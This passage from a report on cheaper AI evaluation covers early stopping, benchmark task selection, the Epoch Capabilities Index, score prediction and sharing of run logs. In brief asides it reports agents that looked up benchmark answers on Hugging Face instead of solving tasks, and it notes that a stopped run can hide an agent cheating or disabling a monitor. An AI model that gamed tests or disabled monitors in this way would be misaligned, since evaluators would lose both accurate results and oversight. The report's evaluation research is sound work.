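| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 85% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |

At the 95% threshold, a $715 pass on SWE-bench Verified would cost roughly $500 if the bill fell in line with the tokens.

EarlyEval can underrate strong agents by more than its average error. It predicted success poorly outside SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues used only its failure predictions for their rankings. These predictions can only lower an agent's score, by counting a success as a failure, and an agent with more successes has more that can be miscounted. On Terminal-Bench with an unfamiliar model, the average agent lost 2.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 with the OpenHands scaffold, one of the top three agents, lost 4.6.

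Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, not for final scores. It also can't help with a new benchmark with no past runs.

A tester can combine early stopping with task selection. Removing 58% of the tasks, and 30% of the tokens used on the rest, would cut the cost to about 29% of the original. The real saving would probably be smaller, because task selection favors medium-difficulty tasks, whose outcomes are likely to be harder to predict early.

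### Putting partial results on one scale

Testers can also save money by leaving out whole benchmarks, but it is then difficult to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares such models with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, an average of only about seven scores per model.

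The index gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

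For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Rearranging the formula gives each model's ability:

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

- For model A, 145.4 + 0.364/0.08 is about 150.
- For model B, 145.4 − 1.099/0.21 is about 140.

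The formula can then fill in the missing scores. Model A should get about 72% on ARC-AGI, and model B about 39% on WeirdML.

This comparison works because other models have been tested on both benchmarks, which shows how hard one is relative to the other. The link could also be indirect, with some models tested on WeirdML and a third benchmark, and others on that third benchmark and ARC-AGI. Without any such link, the two scores wouldn't show which model was stronger.

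Small errors in a score can greatly change a model's estimated ability. If model A had scored 54% instead of 59%, its estimate would be 2.5 points lower. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so 2.5 points would be a difference of about 40% in time horizon. Scores near 0% or 100% are even less informative, because models of very different ability can get them. Epoch AI therefore counts only scores between 10% and 90% towards its minimum of four scores, and publishes a 90% uncertainty interval for each model.

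A larger problem is that a single number can't fully describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A highly specialised model can therefore score low on the index and still be very good at its speciality. The method may also overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet.

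*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes each model with two underlying numbers instead of one. Its method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, where less than a quarter of the scores are filled in. Given a model's scores on five fairly cheap benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, it recovered the model's published scores with a median error of 4.55 points. However, the authors chose those five benchmarks using the same table, and counted the five known scores as having no error.

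A more realistic test on 27 models used only data from before each model's release. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the known scores again count as perfect predictions. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ranked the two correctly 92% of the time.

With errors this small, the predictions can help a tester decide which benchmarks to run on a model, but they don't replace test results. Many of the scores in the table also come from developers, whose settings may differ.

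### Sharing logs and infrastructure

A tester who reuses someone else's run pays nothing for its tokens. Ndzomga ran no agents and used results from 242 HAL runs that had cost about $46,000. Asgari and colleagues also ran no agents and reused many of HAL's results. Shi and colleagues trained EarlyEval entirely on public logs.

All of these studies needed more detail than a published average. Ndzomga recommends that testers publish a simple file with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Full logs are even more useful, because others can use them to check for cheating or see whether a run reached its token cap. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to predict a new model's scores from earlier models' saved answers, even when the models answered different questions.

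Sharing software saves staff time, which the other methods mostly don't. With HAL's shared software, Kapoor and colleagues cut the time needed both to set up a benchmark and to run the evaluation from weeks to hours. A small team could therefore test more models without hiring anyone, although it would still have to review the results.

Old results are easier to reuse if later testers can reproduce the original test conditions. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a standard set of tools for scientific research. Its search tool can hide papers published after a set date, so a newer agent doesn't benefit from newer papers. The software also records each agent's model use, which lets testers recalculate costs when prices change.

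One of the two main risks of sharing results is that a tester's mistake can spread to everyone who reuses them. HAL's team caught the scaffold that leaked test data, but a tester who had already copied the scores would have copied the error too. Some duplicate runs are worth paying for as a check.

Second, public logs can reveal the tasks and answers. In HAL's runs, some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. Logs from a test of hacking ability could also show readers how to carry out an attack. Testers would have to share such logs privately, under agreements about who can see them.

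### Waiting for lower prices

A tester can also put off an expensive test until it becomes affordable. Waiting saves little if the tester wants to evaluate the same model, because the price of a model already on sale falls by only about 7% a year. A $6,000 test would still cost about $5,600 a year later.

The large savings come from testing a newer, cheaper model that performs at the same level. If the cost of that level of performance falls 5- to 13-fold in a year, the test would cost about $460 to $1,200. But the result would describe the newer model, which might have a similar average score to the older one and still differ in which tasks it can do or how it responds to harmful requests.

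Meanwhile, people would have been using the original model for a year. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models by then could complete tasks about ten times as long. Waiting is reasonable for filling gaps in a historical record or checking whether a known ability has reached cheap models. It is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release, especially an open-weight model, whose developer can't take back downloaded copies.

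### Using these methods to look for dangerous abilities

A test for dangerous abilities usually has to show whether a model can do a particular thing, and a good ranking may not answer that. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 30 hard ones that no earlier model has solved. Two new models get these results:

| Invented model | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total |
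|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 54 |
| B | 30 of 30 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 55 |

Ndzomga's filter would keep only the medium tasks and put A slightly ahead. This ranking error is small, but the filter would also remove the only evidence that B can do something no earlier model could. If the hard tasks were cyberattacks, B's three successes on them would be the most important result of the test.

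Similarly, AISI's staff had already tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview when they received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. A filter based on earlier results would have dropped at least one of these attacks, since no model had completed both. Ndzomga's method is meant for routine rankings, and Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute ability.

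A tester can choose hard tasks instead. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each task in advance. On SWE-bench Verified, agents typically failed 53 of the 100 tasks it rated hardest, compared with 27 of 100 random ones. The method needs no past runs, so it would also work on a new test. It gives a very poor estimate of the overall success rate, but that matters less to a tester who is looking for any success at all.

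Early stopping is risky for a similar reason. On Terminal-Bench with an unfamiliar model, about one in ten of the runs that EarlyEval stopped as failures would have succeeded. An unusually capable model may be more likely to recover where earlier models gave up, and a tester needs to see those successes. Stopping a run also hides anything the agent would have done later, such as cheating or disabling a monitor.

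Predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions works less well when the model is stronger than the ones used to make the prediction. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. For stronger models, few of the methods were more accurate than the model's average score on a random sample of questions. They concluded that prediction fails where testers need it most, on new models of unknown ability.

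Cybersecurity tests also change quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers warning that models can take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay hard for years. Each replacement test starts without the past results that task selection and EarlyEval need.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of its index for cybersecurity. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index includes almost none, and a model needs results on only two relevant benchmarks to get a value. This makes it useful for noticing unusually strong models. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* used about 15 such benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, and most measured how well a model can exploit a weakness. An attacker also has to find the weakness, so a high value doesn't show that a model can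 carry out a whole attack. A model with a low value might still occasionally succeed.

Breaking a long task into stages can make rare successes cheaper to study. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, who ran two early Gemini models ten times from the start of each of four stages. Both models failed every run without help. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700, a far lower limit than ten failed attempts at the whole task could support. But an agent that reaches a later stage by itself may be in a better position than one that starts there. Other researchers have found that testing stages separately can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

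Sharing results is the most useful of these approaches for rare successes, because it adds evidence instead of replacing it with predictions. If a model fails a dangerous task in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If ten testers each contribute ten failed runs of the same model under comparable settings, that upper limit drops to about 3%. The testers have to agree on the task, scaffold and token cap beforehand, and they still need to pay for the runs.

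The methods that rely on prediction are better suited to deciding which models to test in full. Suppose a full test costs $6,000 in tokens and a shortened one costs $1,800. With $240,000, a tester could give 40 models the full test, or screen 100 models with the shortened test and give ten of them the full one. The screening should include some of the hardest tasks, run to the end. The tester should also choose two or three of the ten at random from the models that did badly, to check whether the shortened test is missing anything.
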